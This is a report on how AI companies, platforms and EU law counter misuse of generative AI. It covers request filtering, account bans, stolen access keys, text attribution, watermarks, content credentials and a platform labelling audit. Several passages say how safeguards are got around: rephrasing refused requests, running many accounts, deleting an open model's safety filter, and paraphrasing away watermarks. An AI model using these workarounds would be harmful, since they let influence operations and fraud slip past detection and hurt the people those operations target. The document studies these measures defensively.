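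*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sets out the main options for AI companies. A company can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, and close accounts that break the rules. It could also keep a database of everything its model writes, so that investigators could match a suspicious post to the user who requested it. This would threaten other users' privacy, require a lot of computing and sometimes produce false matches. Restrictions may also prevent more legitimate use than misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff.

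Refusals often slow operators rather than stop them, as when Claude and ChatGPT users rephrased their requests. Bans are also easy to get around. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, had 29 Claude accounts. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters attacked other organisations for about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one victim. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented this, because the key belonged to a genuine customer.

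Anthropic reports that it disrupted the activity in all of its published cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but attackers may also have had little need for such capable models, because cheaper ones can write a post or a phishing email well enough. No company has published an estimate of how much misuse it fails to notice.

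OpenAI found that some attackers use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an attacker's activity unless they share information. Anthropic says it passes intelligence to authorities and other companies where appropriate, and OpenAI's tip about one influence operation shows that sharing can work.

The style of a text might show which company to warn, but an investigator who relied on it could easily warn the wrong one. In Iyyer's study, three of the five models tested named the right lab for about 98% or more of the stories, news articles and op-eds written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The same three models were right about other labs' texts at most 35% of the time. They also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output.

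These measures do not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer has no logs to search and no account to close, and users can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

The remaining way to stop such an operator is to make accounts harder to get, for example through the identity checks or small fees that Anderljung and Hazell mention. A fee of €1 would be about 77 times the average price of a fake X account in 2025, which would matter to someone who needs thousands of accounts. The fee would also put off some genuine users, and identity checks could endanger dissidents who rely on pseudonyms.

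### Content credentials and watermarks

A platform can look for a mark that the AI tool left in a file instead of guessing whether AI made it. Content credentials are a signed record of where a file came from and how someone edited it. The tool signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature. The check fails if someone alters the file or the record. But anyone can delete the record, and the file then looks like any other file without one.

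A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it is harder to remove by accident. In an image, the pattern is made of tiny changes to the pixels. In text, the model slightly favours certain words, and software can detect this pattern if the passage is long enough. Paraphrasing the text with another model can remove the watermark, according to Anderljung and Hazell, and a tweet may be too short to carry one.

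In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) tested whether platforms act on these marks. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks.

| Platform | Uploads that the platform labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
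| X | 7 of 17 |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). They also removed most of the marks during processing, so a video downloaded and reposted elsewhere would usually carry less evidence of its origin. The surviving marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read.

Provenance marks, such as content credentials, work best when people aren't trying to hide their use of AI. A file with valid credentials that name an AI tool is almost certainly AI-made, but a file without a mark may still be AI-made, because an operator can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one.

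### What EU law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act covers the creation of AI content, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers its spread on platforms.

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose this. The rules took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until the start of December to comply. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which may cover much of what ordinary users post. Covert operations are not exempt, but they are unlikely to label their deepfakes.

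The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate, and consider how manipulation through fake or automated accounts adds to those risks. The law lists labels for deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require them. Guidelines from 2024 recommend labels around elections, and Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed a code of conduct that commits them to policies against deceptive uses of AI. X lets users label AI content but, unlike the other three, doesn't explicitly require it.

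In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly because X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who was buying them. A badge makes an impostor's account more convincing. The AI Act's transparency duties are too new to judge by their penalties.

The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives a better idea of what users see. They collected 10,722 posts from late August 2026 searches on subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 500 by hand. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on sensitive subjects carried a label applied by the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Their broad definition, based on the Commission's guidelines, can count a realistic video of an invented person as a deepfake. The sample was small, and judging by eye whether AI made something is uncertain, so the true rate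 could be noticeably higher or lower. TikTok did much worse with the altered influencer videos about Canada, very few of which carried its AI label.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database, but outsiders can't filter it for AI labels. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown. Between January 2025 and September 2026, about 9% of its recorded decisions concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of those removed the content or reduced its visibility. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not tell from the database how much AI content the platforms had missed.
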